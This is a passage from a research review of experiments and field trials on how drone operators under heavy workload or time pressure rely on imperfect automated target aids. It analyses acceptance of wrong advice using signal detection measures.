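| Shillig and colleagues, 2025 | 2 to 7 | No target aid | None | Unclear | No |

Of these 11 experiments, only the one by Ruff and colleagues is known to have directly measured whether people caught wrong advice. The false alarms in the Air Force experiment with simulated video provide indirect evidence of this. Eight others measured workload, speed, accuracy or awareness, and the RoboLeader experiment also recorded how often people enlarged the video feeds. The brief account of the 2003 study by Draper and colleagues does not include its measures. None of the 11 is known to have varied fleet size and event rate separately.

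This count excludes *Management of Multiple UAVs with Imperfect Automation* (Levinthal and Wickens, 2006), which compared two and four drones with imperfect aids. This design suits the question well if responses to right and wrong advice are scored separately for each fleet size.

These experiments therefore give good evidence that larger fleets can increase workload and harm performance, but little evidence that larger fleets make people accept a larger share of wrong advice. People made few false identifications with four feeds, which is evidence against such an effect, but only for an easy search with no competing tasks.

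The more reliable an aid is, the more recommendations researchers also need to study how people respond to its errors. Suppose people accept 20% of wrong recommendations with two drones and 30% with four. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 wrong recommendations for each fleet size, even if every decision were independent. An aid that was right 95% of the time would have to make about 5,800 recommendations for each fleet size to produce that many errors.

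## Experiments that raise task demand with the fleet held constant

Experimenters can separate the effects of task load and fleet size by adding other work while keeping the fleet the same. Any change in how operators use the aid must then come from the added load.

Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, raised task demand for 101 students, who each supervised four simulated drones for an hour. An aid that was right 80% of the time helped them with two surveillance tasks. In the image-analysis task, they counted the diamonds among 19 to 26 symbols laid over a picture. The aid highlighted one of eight possible answers, and students had 30 seconds to respond. In the weapon-release task, they had 20 seconds to decide whether the marks on a degraded picture correctly identified the hostile tanks, which differed only slightly from allied ones.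 The aid recommended whether to authorize the strike.

Students in both load conditions received these two tasks equally often, and the pictures were no harder to judge in the high-demand condition. But status lights, radio calls, chat messages and pairs of digits to compare came about eight times as often in that condition. This raised the total from 6 tasks a minute to 14, by Lin's count.

| | Low demand | High demand |
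|---|---|---|
| Average workload rating (0 to 100) | 46.2 | 57.1 |
| Correct responses, both tasks | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Agreement with the aid, image analysis | about 75.7% | about 75.5% |
| Agreement with the aid, weapon release | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Items never opened, image analysis | about 2.0 | about 4.8 |
| Items never opened, weapon release | about 5.8 | 12.0 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the averages that Lin reports.

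Busier students left more than twice as many items unopened, a clear increase. They also agreed with the aid slightly less across both tasks, but this drop was not quite significant (p = 0.051), and nearly all of it came from the harder weapon-release task.

Students neglected these items even though the instructions ranked both surveillance tasks above the extra work. The Air Force Academy cadets, by contrast, had mostly neglected their lower-priority tasks. Lin's result fits the attention account better, since students seem to have taken time from more important aided tasks to do manual ones. But Lin analyzed only the surveillance tasks, so we don't know how well students kept up with the other tasks.

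### Why lower agreement may not mean less dependence

Lin's "reliance" figure counts all the recommendations that students followed, right or wrong, which this report calls acceptance. A student who checked perfectly would agree with this aid 80% of the time. Average agreement was lower, so students must have failed to follow some correct advice. Lin considers this disuse of a fairly reliable aid when students most needed it.

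Part of the fall may come from how Lin calculated agreement. Half of the students worked under management by consent, where an item that timed out counted as not following the aid. If a student answers 100 recommendations and follows 76, the score is 76%. If the student later lets 10 of 100 lapse and follows 76% of the other 90, the score falls to 68%, although the student follows the same share of the recommendations they answer. The weapon-release task had both the larger increase in unopened items and the larger fall in agreement, as we would expect if lapsed items were lowering the score.

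Students agreed with the aid less at high demand, but they did not necessarily catch more of its errors. Correct advice that a student follows raises accuracy and agreement equally, so subtracting agreement from accuracy leaves the wrong recommendations that students corrected minus the wrong ones they accepted. Across both tasks, this difference was 5.4 points at low demand and 4.1 at high demand. If students had answered every item, they would have accepted about 7 of every 20 wrong recommendations at low demand and 8 at high demand. This calculation is rough, and lapsed items could account for the small increase, but it suggests that acceptance of wrong advice changed little.

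Differences between students also make it hard to interpret high agreement with the aid as carelessness. Students who rated themselves as more expert at action games were more accurate on the weapon-release task (r = 0.37), agreed with the aid more often (r = 0.33), and left fewer items unopened. Because the aid was right four times in five, following it more often may show that someone is doing the task well. Students' ratings of their trust in the aid did not predict how often they agreed with it.

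### When neglect becomes acceptance

The other half of Lin's students worked under management by exception. They left 7.1 items unopened per task, compared with 5.1 under management by consent. They also agreed with the aid slightly more (75.6% versus 72.8%), but were no more or less accurate.

Under exception, the system also acted on the unopened items. If a fifth of the 7.1 unopened items were wrong, about 1.4 errors per task went through this way in an hour. Load therefore clearly raised neglect in Lin's experiment but did not raise measured agreement. Neglect alone can let more errors through, as expected from the queueing example.

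### Two hours with little to do

Low demand may also change how people use an aid. A later experiment on the same simulator tested 131 students for two hours with four drones and only about two tasks a minute. The surveillance tasks were the same, and all were done under management by consent. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 87% of the time for others.

Students agreed with the aid less often on the weapon-release task as the session went on, especially when using the poorer aid. The researchers had thought that tired students might accept more advice to save effort. Agreement on image analysis showed no clear trend. Students also left more items unopened after the first 45 minutes.

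On the weapon-release task, students at first agreed with the aid more often than it was right, and by the end they agreed less often. The early figure is good evidence of unjustified acceptance, because someone who follows 70 of 100 recommendations from an aid that is right 60 times must have followed at least 10 wrong ones. The later figure doesn't rule out the same problem, since someone who follows only 50 could still be following many wrong ones.

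The researchers suggest that judging the aid's advice was itself a task, and that tired students dropped it by ignoring the aid. Students with the poorer aid may also have learned that it was often wrong and sensibly followed it less, but that doesn't explain well why agreement also fell with the better aid.

Weapon-release accuracy with the poorer aid stayed steady for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may have encouraged a final effort. The recovery suggests that accuracy had fallen partly because students lost motivation.

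So on long, quiet missions, a tired operator may ignore the aid's good advice or fail to open the image at all, rather than approve whatever the aid recommends. But the students in this experiment had something to do about every 30 seconds, which kept them busier than many surveillance flights would, and they worked for only two hours, much less than a normal shift.

### Wrong strikes at a faster tempo

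A count of harmful errors is more informative than an agreement score. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports wrong strikes in the MIT experiment described earlier, in which 12 people supervised four drones. It gives separate counts for the slower sessions and the faster ones, which required more replanning.

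The management-by-exception version of the scheduling aid, which fired weapons unless the operator objected, did best on several measures. In the faster session, its users had significantly higher mission scores than users of the version that recommended schedule changes, but not significantly higher than people who had only a table or a timeline.

Some targets were cancelled during the mission, and a red message with a sound alerted the operator. Striking a cancelled target counted as an error. Mitchell and colleagues call the cancelled targets "friendly" in their summary, but the simulation defined them only as targets that no longer appeared in the orders.

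These errors did increase with tempo. Participants made one in the slower sessions and seven in the faster ones, a significant difference (p = 0.034). Each participant nominally had three chances to make the error in the faster session and two in the slower one, but this accounts for little of the increase, because the error rate also rose, from about 4% (1 of 24) to about 19% (7 of 36). The actual number of chances varied because a drone had to reach the cancelled target first.

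It is less clear that a faster tempo made people depend more on the automation. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell see possible evidence of automation bias under management by exception, where operators let the computer fire at cancelled targets. They did so even though they had less to do by hand than users of the other versions and seemed to understand current events best.

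The main problem with this explanation is that people with the plain table also made more wrong strikes than users of the two intermediate versions. They had to arm and fire the weapons themselves, so they can't have been leaving the decision to an automated system. Forgetting or overlooking a cancellation would explain the errors with both versions. There were only eight errors in total, and the differences between versions were not significant.

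Users of the automatic version also may not have understood events better. Cummings and Mitchell say that finding came from questions asked in the chat window. The longer report by Mitchell and colleagues gives the same statistics but attributes them to observers' ratings, which the researchers used because the two measures disagreed. The ratings depended partly on how long drones waited at targets because the operator hadn't noticed them. Drones that fire automatically seldom have to wait for the operator, so automatic firing could have raised the ratings without improving anyone's understanding.

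A wrong strike under management by exception shows that the operator failed to object in time, but not whether they never checked the orders, misunderstood them or noticed the error too late. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record whether operators opened the message and looked at the warning before the weapon fired.

The same experiment suggests another way load could affect dependence. One version's predictions of busy periods were highly likely to come true for the next five minutes but much less certain 10 to 15 minutes ahead. According to Cummings and Mitchell, operators allowed for this difference at low workload but treated all the predictions as equally likely to come true when they were busy.

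A busy operator might similarly give a doubtful target label the same weight as a nearly certain one. But Cummings and Mitchell based their conclusion on how people managed their schedules, and the display did not show how uncertain each prediction was. Showing the uncertainty might help, although it would give the operator one more thing to read.

### Ignoring a drone to keep control of the others

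Some overloaded operators in the MIT experiment stopped supervising one or more drones. Others tried to keep up with all four and missed most of their deadlines. Cummings and Mitchell saw these responses only in the sessions with more replanning.

Two operators illustrate the difference. One concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a dangerous area. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. The second operator eventually sent two drones home, but the mission had already suffered badly.

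The two examples show that neglecting some vehicles can be deliberate and useful. An operator who can't check the images from four drones may do better to check two properly than to approve labels from all four after a glance. But two examples can't establish that dropping vehicles is the better strategy, since the first operator may have been more skilled.

Neglecting a drone that only collects images poses little immediate danger, because it can wait or return to base, but a drone that fires unless someone objects still needs supervision. Cummings and Mitchell therefore suggest that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but more acceptable for reconnaissance.

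### Switching on the aid when the operator struggles

Adaptive aiding is another way to deal with overload, in which software gives the operator more help when it detects signs of difficulty. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested this with 16 people who each supervised one aerial drone and one ground vehicle. During five-minute missions, participants identified targets in the drone's images, helped the ground vehicle past obstacles, answered messages and watched for icons that moved on a map.

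The researchers used the map to judge when people needed help. Their earlier experiment with 16 other people had shown that busier operators noticed fewer map changes even without an aid. When no vehicle alert was flashing, raising the number of targets from 10 to 20 reduced the share of changes they noticed from 42% to 28%. When the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing, they noticed only about 13%.

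In the main experiment, every mission had 20 targets. Participants worked without a target aid, with one that always came on halfway through the mission, or with one that came on halfway only if they had noticed fewer than half of the map changes by then. The table gives their results. Its first two rows cover the second half of the mission.

| | No aid | Aid always switched on | Aid switched on if needed |
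|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Average workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The target aid helped people keep up with their other work and respond correctly to more of the radio calls addressed to them. With the adaptive version, they were even better at noticing map changes and had an even lower workload, but its advantage on the situation questions was not significant.

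The adaptive aid came on in all the missions with the harder radio task and in all but four of the 32 with the easier one, so in most cases participants got the same aid at the same moment as they did when it always came on. Matching the aid to each person's needs, which Parasuraman and colleagues credit for the additional improvement, therefore seems unlikely to have made so much difference.

Making the radio task harder reduced the share of map changes people noticed from 36% to 27% overall. The adaptive aid was not significantly more useful under this heavier load, although the researchers had expected it to be. The results are good evidence for giving busy people a target aid, but weak evidence for switching it on adaptively.

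They also reveal little about dependence on an imperfect aid. Parasuraman and colleagues do not state how reliable the aid was or report whether people corrected its labels, and they did not analyze identification performance once the aid took over that task. People noticed more map changes, which shows that they had more attention for the map, but we would expect this whether they checked the aid's labels or simply accepted them.

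In 2011, De Visser and Parasuraman tested target recognition with imperfect aids of low, medium and high reliability. People working with the aid did better than either people or the aid alone. In a second experiment, an aid that responded to task load produced lower workload and higher trust than one that stayed on. These results suggest that imperfect aids are worthwhile even for busy operators, but operators may still often accept the aid's mistakes even when the team performs better.

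Adaptive aiding could even make those mistakes harder to catch, because the aid turns on when the operator notices least. Briefly returning the automated task to the operator, as Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy did in 1996, would add to the overload. It may be better to automate or postpone messages and other minor duties, so that the operator has more time to inspect the images. A test of either approach would need to include wrong labels in both quiet and busy periods, and to count separately how many the operator confirms and how many they never open.

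## Accept-or-reject experiments under time pressure and high workload

Lin's agreement score combined right and wrong recommendations, but accept-or-reject experiments let researchers score the two separately. Many of these experiments shorten the time for each decision instead of adding other tasks, so they directly test the effect of time pressure.

If hurried people accept more wrong advice, they may be depending more on the aid. Or they may be checking each recommendation as carefully as before but judging it less well, like someone who sees an image for two seconds instead of ten. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers.

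### Two reasons for accepting more wrong advice

Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias, or c, measures how ready the person is to accept advice of either kind:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a proportion to a standard normal score, which is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice.

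Suppose an unhurried operator accepts 90% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. The table shows three ways a heavier load could change these rates. The last two columns assume the aid is right 80% of the time.

| Operator | H | F | d′ | c | Share of all advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 | 76% | 88% |
| Readier to accept, judges as well as before | 96% | 37% | 2.1 | −0.7 | 84% | 89% |
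| Judges less well, no readier to accept | 79% | 35% | 1.2 | −0.2 | 70% | 76% |
| Accepts a quarter of the advice unseen | 92.5% | 40% | 1.7 | −0.6 | 82% | 86% |

An operator who becomes readier to accept advice confirms 37% of the aid's errors, and one who becomes worse at judging it confirms 35%, so F alone hardly distinguishes them. Their responses to correct advice do distinguish them, because the first operator accepts more of it than before and the second accepts less. The second operator therefore accepts less advice overall, so only the first has become more dependent on the aid.

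The hurried operator also makes slightly more correct decisions, because the unhurried operator was rejecting a lot of good advice. Greater dependence therefore helps only if the aid is reliable enough. The same shift would raise correct decisions from about 90% to 94% with an aid that is right 95% of the time, but lower them from 86% to 83% with one that is right 60% of the time.

In the last row, the operator accepts some advice without looking and checks the rest normally, as in the time-budget example. Sensitivity (d′) falls and bias moves towards acceptance, even though the checks are as accurate as before. A fall in d′ therefore doesn't rule out growing dependence.

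Unanswered recommendations can distort these measures, as they can distort agreement scores like Lin's. If the unhurried operator ran out of time on a tenth of the recommendations and the researchers counted these as errors, H would fall to 81% and F would rise to 28%. Sensitivity would drop from 2.1 to 1.5, even though the operator judged the answered cases no less accurately than before.

### Hurried decisions about vehicles and targets

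Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in a simulated vehicle-management task. An aid recommended an uncrewed vehicle for each mission, and people had to assign the best one. When they had 12 seconds, they used the aid's advice less accurately and rated their workload higher.

Lower accuracy does not by itself show that people depended more on the aid. In the example above, becoming readier to accept an 80% reliable aid hardly changed the number of correct decisions, while judging less well reduced it sharply. Poorer judgement is therefore the more natural explanation, unless people were already accepting too much, in which case accepting more would also lower accuracy. Running out of time may also have lowered accuracy. In a later experiment with a similar task, the researchers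 scored unanswered missions as incorrect.

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) provides more direct evidence of growing dependence. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with a diagnostic aid, and the researchers varied both the aid's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure depended more on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when reliability was low. A shift in bias would produce this pattern. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could keep people from depending too little on a good aid. That would be risky for a drone operator, since an aid that works well over open country may do much worse over a town.

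In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had participants look for target letters in simulated medical images, either unaided or with a highly reliable aid. They recorded participants' decisions and used mouse movements to measure how much they searched. Time pressure lowered sensitivity only when participants worked unaided. Participants searched less under time pressure and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this to mean that participants followed the aid without thoroughly checking it.

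The steady sensitivity is consistent with this, because d′ here measures how well the person and aid together told images with targets from images without them, not how well people told right advice from wrong. An aid that flags 90% of images with targets and 10% of those without has a d′ of about 2.6. A person who accepts all its advice will also score about 2.6, however little time they have, but will correct none of its errors. Good joint performance under pressure can therefore result from dependence. The participants did not accept all the advice, since they and the aid together always did worse than the aid alone.

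*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports earlier luggage-screening experiments in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. Time pressure harmed performance as much with the aid as without it when the aid's advice came before the inspection, but harmed only people working unaided when the advice came afterwards. People with the aid still usually performed worse than the aid alone, and time pressure never improved overall performance, so these experiments do not support the idea that hurrying people makes them use a good aid better. A target aid usually marks the image before the operator has looked at it, which is the less favourable order.

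### Recent experiments with AI advice

Two recent experiments had people judge an image first and then see a computer's answer, which makes it possible to count how often people changed their minds. In both, time pressure increased the influence of the computer's advice but did not clearly make people accept more of its errors.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and then gave a final answer without seeing the photographs again. The system was right in 92.3% of cases, and participants knew this.

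Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after 2-second views and 14.8% after 10-second views. Hua and colleagues point out that the short views made first answers worse, so people disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to change their answers. The extra changes therefore don't necessarily mean that people had become more willing to defer.

The results for the system's errors are less certain. Seeing a wrong answer from the system reduced accuracy, relative to that of first answers, by 44% after 2-second views, 45% after 5-second views and 31% after 10-second views. Participants seem to have accepted more errors under time pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with an easier set of faces showed a similar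 overall pattern but no significant effects.

Participants were poor at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones at any speed. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that, when their first answer differed from the system's, they switched to the system's answer about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2. They could no longer see the photographs, so they had little to go on except how confident they had been. A drone operator who can reopen the image has a better chance of catching an error, if there is time.

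In the other experiment, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 experts trained in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

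An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, a threshold used to decide whether a sample is suitable for DNA sequencing. In about 7% of the assisted cases, an expert whose unaided estimate was correct switched to an incorrect one after seeing an incorrect estimate from the AI. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates further from the true value.

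With 28 people and 20 images, 7% comes to about 40 cases, or roughly 20 with a time limit and 20 without, if the rates were similar. That is too few to rule out a moderate increase. No group repeated the estimates without the AI, so some experts may have crossed the 25% line only because they judged an image differently two weeks later.

Because the estimates were numbers, Rosbach and colleagues could also measure how far experts moved towards the AI. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

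weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the AI's weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model based on the same idea and found that the AI's estimates had more influence under time pressure, though still slightly less than the experts' own first estimates. More experienced experts depended less on the AI. An expert could give the AI more weight without crossing the 25% line, which may be why its influence grew while the number of reversals did not.

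Asking people for a first judgement may also have limited their dependence on the advice. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in medical emergencies, making people decide provisionally before they see a recommendation can make them less likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. Time pressure might have a larger effect when people see the aid's answer from the start.

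### Army aviators under high workload

Workload can come from multitasking as well as time pressure. Ranes and colleagues studied how 17 US Army aviators used automation while doing four tasks at once. The aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, completed four five-minute trials of the Army's version of the MATB, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90%. They could hand over any task to the automation whenever they wanted. A prompt also suggested doing so when their performance on a task fell below a threshold. Switching the automation on in response to the prompt counted as compliance.

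The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. Their ratings averaged 20.8 when they complied and 15.9 when they did not. Ranes and colleagues see this compliance as a practical way for people with limited attention to cope with high demands.

That explanation is plausible, but the association does not establish it. Prompts appeared when an aviator was doing badly, and one who was doing very badly would have had both a higher workload and more reason to accept help. Accepting help could also have raised workload, because an aviator who hands over a task must then monitor the automation as well. The researchers varied task load, but they compared two orders of easier and harder periods (3-9-6-9-3 and 9-3-9-6-9 on their difficulty scale), and the order did not predict how much people used automation. A stronger test would send prompts at random moments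 in easy and hard periods, so that their timing did not depend on performance.

Even if the effect were proven, we could infer little from it about whether operators accept wrong advice. The prompts were offers to take over a task, whereas a target aid's advice is a judgment about what is in an image. Ranes and colleagues did not classify the prompts as right or wrong, so we can't calculate d′ or c from their results.

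They also use "reliance" to mean the amount of time that automation was switched on, which is not the same as failing to look for what an aid has missed. An aviator who leaves the automation on for four minutes and watches it closely would get the same score as one who leaves it on for four minutes and ignores it. Task performance was about one point higher for each 10% increase in time with automation, but workload ratings were not lower. The researchers suggest that aviators kept monitoring the automation, which would make high "reliance" compatible with careful checking.

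The automation's reliability made no clear difference to how long the aviators used it. They may have considered 70% reliability good enough, as the researchers suggest, but with 17 people the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* reports an experiment on planning missile strikes in which people used the automation more often under time pressure but did not clearly change how they solved the problem. This result also leaves open whether they checked the automation's plans less, since they could have asked for more plans and still checked every one.

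### Explaining the advice

If people accept wrong advice because checking it takes too long, transparency (showing how the aid reached its recommendation) might make checking quicker. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, more transparency helped people use advice more accurately, but it did not remove the harm done by the shorter time limit. Explanations also take time to read, and a person with 12 seconds may not finish one.

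Experiments without added time pressure suggest another limit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students made 200 decisions in a similar vehicle task, with up to 25 seconds for each. The aid was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed which conditions, such as rain, the aid had considered and how it had adjusted each vehicle's scores. An attentive student could see when the aid had left out a factor or used the wrong number.

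The explanations helped students accept more correct advice but not reject more wrong advice. Sensitivity rose, and bias shifted towards agreeing with the aid. Bias can shift this way even when people accept no more wrong advice, because c depends on H as well as F. If H rises from 90% to 95% while F stays at 20%, d′ rises from 2.1 to 2.5 and c moves from −0.2 to −0.4.

People may also treat an explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants could accept a small penalty to verify advice with a calculator. Those with more transparent advice used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate. This saved effort and did no measurable harm on average, but it would be a poor result if the explanation was meant to help people catch more errors.

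Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let participants ask for a fuller explanation when they wanted one. Participants did so on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but they used advice no more accurately than with a fixed display. Fuller explanations did not improve accuracy in this experiment even when everyone received them, although an analysis combining the research group's experiments did find a benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that explanations have not offset the harm caused by adding other tasks, so the limitation is not confined to short deadlines.

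A more drastic option is to remove the recommendation and show only the supporting information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people examined the information more closely without a recommendation. But they decided faster and more accurately with one, so removing it would probably hurt an overloaded operator more than it helped.

### Showing the aid's confidence

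A confidence display could show a busy operator which recommendations most need checking. In the 2024 experiment with 131 students, about half saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned beforehand that these terms meant 90% and 60%.

The students used the confidence display. When it showed that the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, took longer and reported more workload. Their bias changed but their sensitivity did not, so they seem to have become more suspicious of doubtful advice without getting better at finding its errors. Overall, they did no better than students without the display.

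How much a display of the aid's confidence can help depends on how accurate the low-confidence advice is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts its results with those of McGuirl and Sarter, whose pilots had an aid that was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. Those pilots could improve by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. That strategy fails when low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, because most of the rejected advice would be correct.

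The students also had no other task. The researchers suggest that confidence information might help more when people have other tasks and less time to verify advice, because they could use it to decide where to spend that time. Earlier experiments that found a benefit from graded alarms included a second task. But the busy operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment treated near and distant predictions as equally certain, so high workload could also lead people to overlook differences in confidence.

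### More care and more time

Telling people that a decision is important does not reliably protect them from bad advice. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, larger financial consequences led people to use the calculator more often and reject more wrong advice. By contrast, *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people with more at stake took longer to decide but seemed more likely to defer to an AI model when it was wrong. The increase in deference was only a trend, and the two experiments used different tasks. Still, the result shows why decision time is a weak measure of checking, since a person can spend the extra seconds worrying about being wrong and then follow the aid.

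There is better evidence for asking operators to make a provisional judgement before they see the aid's answer. This removed the harm from time pressure in Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, although it can also make people reject good advice. The main difficulty is the extra time. If comparing a first judgement with the aid's answer added 3 seconds to each check in the time-budget example, the operator could make 2.7 checks a minute instead of 3.3, and more recommendations would go unchecked or wait in the queue.

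## Evidence from field trials and military operations

Field trials and military operations seldom leave a record of which recommendations were wrong and how many of the wrong ones operators accepted. But they involve real equipment and real consequences, and some have put one person in charge of far more vehicles than most simulations have.

### One commander and about 100 robots

The largest trials were part of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA program that sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into US Army training towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm at the final exercise in November 2021. On the main days of data collection, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

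One person commanded the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander gave orders, such as to survey a building, rather than steering vehicles, and software could choose suitable vehicles nearby. The team had written much of each mission in advance. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety problems and told the commander which orders to give.

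The vehicles also did not all work at once. On the day official visitors watched, the team set out 91 real vehicles, and 74 of them moved at some point in the first 35 minutes.

To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Software combined these into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) reached that level, which amounts to about half an hour out of 17 hours. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

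That percentage is less certain than the number of scores suggests. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. An average can't show when the commander had too much to look at, which matters because the job depends heavily on vision. The noise meter also failed during every shift. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that stress, which can raise heart and breathing rates, probably inflated some estimates. The commanders' own workload ratings averaged 33, compared with 47 for the sensor-based estimates.

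The timing of the overload is more informative than the total. During one windy shift, when the communications network kept failing, the commander became overloaded while fixing a display fault, although only two test drones were in use. The longest spell of overload began a few minutes later, as the commander tried to give orders through a system that was still malfunctioning. About half an hour after that, more than 100 simulated vehicles were carrying out orders, and workload rose but mostly stayed in the normal range.

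This was not a fair test of fleet size, because the simulated vehicles could not block one another or crash, as some of the real drones did later in the shift. But it shows that a few vehicles with technical problems can give a commander more work than a large fleet without them.

Adams and colleagues did not measure dependence on a target aid. The targets were printed square codes, which software on the vehicles read and matched to a list of hostile people, explosives and other objects. The commander then saw the corresponding icon on the map. Reading a printed code is much easier than recognising a camouflaged truck, and it leaves the commander little to judge, so we cannot infer from the results whether a busy commander would have accepted wrong labels.

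One commander felt "red lined" from having to keep choosing vehicles by hand because they could not trust the software to assign them. The software would assign both real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew.

The heavy workload did not lead the commander to accept the software's choices. The commander knew exactly what the software might get wrong and who could get hurt, whereas an operator with a target aid usually doesn't know which label is wrong. Both commanders had helped develop the system, so they probably understood its faults better than an ordinary operator would. The episode suggests that people under load can resist unreliable automation, but doing so adds to their work.

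*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that another system at the same exercise tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. Success in such a trial would show that one person can command a large swarm, but not how well that person checks the swarm's reports.

### Delivery pilots with more drones but no more events

A study of commercial delivery compared fleet sizes more clearly, though it did not involve targets. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six pilots employed by Wing, a drone-delivery company. The pilots used the company's normal control display to manage simulated drones. Each completed an hour-long session with fewer drones, flying from either 10 or 24 bases, and then another with more drones.

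| | Fewer drones, 10 bases | Fewer drones, 24 bases | More drones, 24 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload predicted by a computer model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own workload ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |

The model predicted overload in every condition, but the sensor estimates never came near the threshold of 60. More than doubling the number of drones had almost no effect on those estimates.

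The drones made their deliveries without help. The pilots' main decision was whether to pause the whole operation because of bad weather or a nearby crewed aircraft. The study varied the number of drones but kept the number of these events the same in every session, which few of the simulated target-search experiments did. It supports the view that extra vehicles add little workload if the operator doesn't have to do anything for them.

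Adams and colleagues go further and say that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm pilots' performance. Six pilots are too few to support such a broad claim, and the session with more drones always came second, when the pilots knew what to expect. The theory is also most plausible for drones that need attention, and these did not. Wing, a delivery company with an interest in showing that one pilot can supervise many drones, helped design the study.

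Near the end of each session, the text on the weather display changed to conditions that required pilots to pause deliveries. Pilots missed this change mainly with the smaller fleets. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries when the researchers questioned them about two minutes after the change, and three still had not after nearly six minutes. Pilots did better in the second session, probably because they had learned to watch for the change.

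Pilots gave the weather display only about 5% of the time they spent looking at the four main displays. As in the gauge experiments, people neglected something that rarely changed, and a smaller fleet did not prevent this. However, the study did not include a target aid or a drone whose automation failed, so it can't show whether pilots with larger fleets would depend more on faulty software.

### NASA's work on one operator and several aircraft

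Live comparisons are rare partly because the US restricts one person from operating several small drones. ASSURE (2021), a research centre for the Federal Aviation Administration, described this restriction as a limit on commercial and public safety drones.

NASA's Langley Research Center flew five drones at once, but each supervisor monitored only one, according to Aerospace America. The researchers tested larger numbers in simulations and with mock-up displays. They concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display.

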